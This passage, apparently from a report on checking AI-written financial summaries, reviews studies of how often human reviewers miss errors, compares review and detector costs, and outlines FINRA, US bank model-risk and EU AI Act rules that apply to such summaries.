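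### How often reviewers miss errors

The calculations so far assume that people correct every error they review, but many finance professionals doubt that their checks catch everything. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey by Macabacus, which sells software for financial documents. Although 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client, 62% believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year.

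The article's headline overstates the survey's findings. Respondents were individuals rather than firms, and some of the errors may have reached only colleagues. Of those who believed an error had got through, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", so they were guessing rather than reporting a known case. The survey covered financial models and presentations as well as summaries. Macabacus surveyed its own users, who may not represent the industry, and it benefits if firms decide they need better checking tools.

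Randall reports that 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors. Junior staff often produce the documents that senior staff review. If junior staff check less because they trust the model, their managers will have more errors to find. Only 23% of firms had a full set of safeguards, which Macabacus defined as approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and a structured review process.

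At $60 an hour, a 30-minute check costs $30, which is 50 times the price of a Fable summary with 4,000 reasoning tokens and 4,000 times the price of a Haiku summary. Checking 10,000 summaries a year would cost $300,000, while generating them would cost $6,000 with Fable or $75 with Haiku.

Experiments with planted errors show how much such checks can miss. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko asked students to inspect a spreadsheet that contained deliberate mistakes. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. If the group members had missed errors independently, each group should have found about 95%. The lower result suggests that some errors are hard for everyone to find, so each extra reviewer doesn't cut the remaining misses by the same proportion.

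Reviewers did worse with fluent text from a language model. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Checking a draft against medical knowledge and patients' records differs from comparing a figure with a filing, but analysts under time pressure could easily make the same mistake of trusting a draft that reads well.

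Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. A reviewer who sees the model's figure before looking at the filing may be similarly influenced. To avoid this, the reviewer can take a few key figures from the filing first and then compare them with the summary.

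Rare errors are also easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same is true of summaries, a more faithful model could make its reviewers less reliable, because they would see so few errors that they stopped expecting any.

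Reviewers might be more alert if they read only the summaries flagged by a detector. Nearly half of those would contain an error, compared with one in 20 if they read everything from the cheaper model. Nobody seems to have tested this for financial text, and reviewers could become less alert if most of the detector's flags are false.

When each undetected error costs $10,000, human review was the cheapest approach in the earlier table only because the table left out the errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers missed a third of the errors in the summaries they see, having them review everything from the cheaper model would cost about $177 per summary instead of $10, because 1.67% of summaries would still contain an error. The better model with a detector would cost about $121.

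A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding summaries with known errors to their normal work, then removing the test summaries before anything reaches a client. If reviewers catch 40 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 79%. The planted errors should resemble those the model actually makes, such as a figure from the wrong column or an invented cause, because obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, since it makes errors less rare.

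### What financial regulators require

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded them in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its rules apply to text from a language model just as they do to text from a person. A brokerage is therefore responsible for a hallucination in a summary it sends to a client, regardless of who developed the model.

Two of these rules matter most for summaries. Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and bans false or misleading statements. It also bans omitting a material fact if that would mislead the reader, so a faithful summary that leaves out a breached loan agreement could still violate the rule. Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise its staff's activities and to have written procedures for doing so.

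In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA lists summarising and extracting information as the top use of generative AI among its member firms and describes hallucinations as a risk. It doesn't set a maximum hallucination rate, but it suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people check the results for errors. These suggestions are not new rules, though a firm that ignored them would find it harder to show that its supervision was adequate.

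Rule 2210 can limit how much human review a detector saves. A qualified supervisor generally has to approve a communication to retail investors before the firm uses it, so a person has to review such a summary whatever the detector finds. The detector can still make that review faster and more accurate. For internal summaries, the firm can have a person review only the ones the detector flags.

The position is less clear for banks. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data, including words, into quantitative estimates. A system that writes prose summaries doesn't fit this definition well. A detector that gives each summary a score from 0 to 1 fits it better, as does a system that extracts figures for use in a credit model.

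The practices in that guidance suit a summariser, whether or not the definition covers one. Banks were expected to test a model before use, monitor its results afterwards, and have knowledgeable people who didn't build it challenge its assumptions. The same principles applied to models bought from vendors. For a summariser, this would mean testing it on the bank's own filings, retesting after each change of model version, and having someone outside the development team examine the errors. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank should check the current version before deciding that a summariser is out of scope.

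The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't treat summarising company filings as a high-risk use. The financial entries on its high-risk list concern individuals rather than companies. They cover systems that assess people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. A tool that summarises Tarnbrook's earnings release for an analyst would therefore not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

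The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a high-risk decision, but not those that profile individuals. A tool that summarises a loan applicant's bank statements could be profiling the applicant if it evaluates their spending habits or reliability, so a lender would need legal advice before relying on the exemption.

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The date does not affect a firm that only summarises company filings, but a lender that also uses AI to assess individuals should confirm which date applies.

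The Act also has a disclosure rule for AI-generated text that a firm publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. A bank that posts machine-written summaries of company results on its website might fall under this rule, although the Act doesn't specify whether company results count as such a matter. The bank would not have to disclose the use of AI if a person had reviewed the text and someone took editorial responsibility for it. This exemption doesn't depend on how many errors the reviewer catches.
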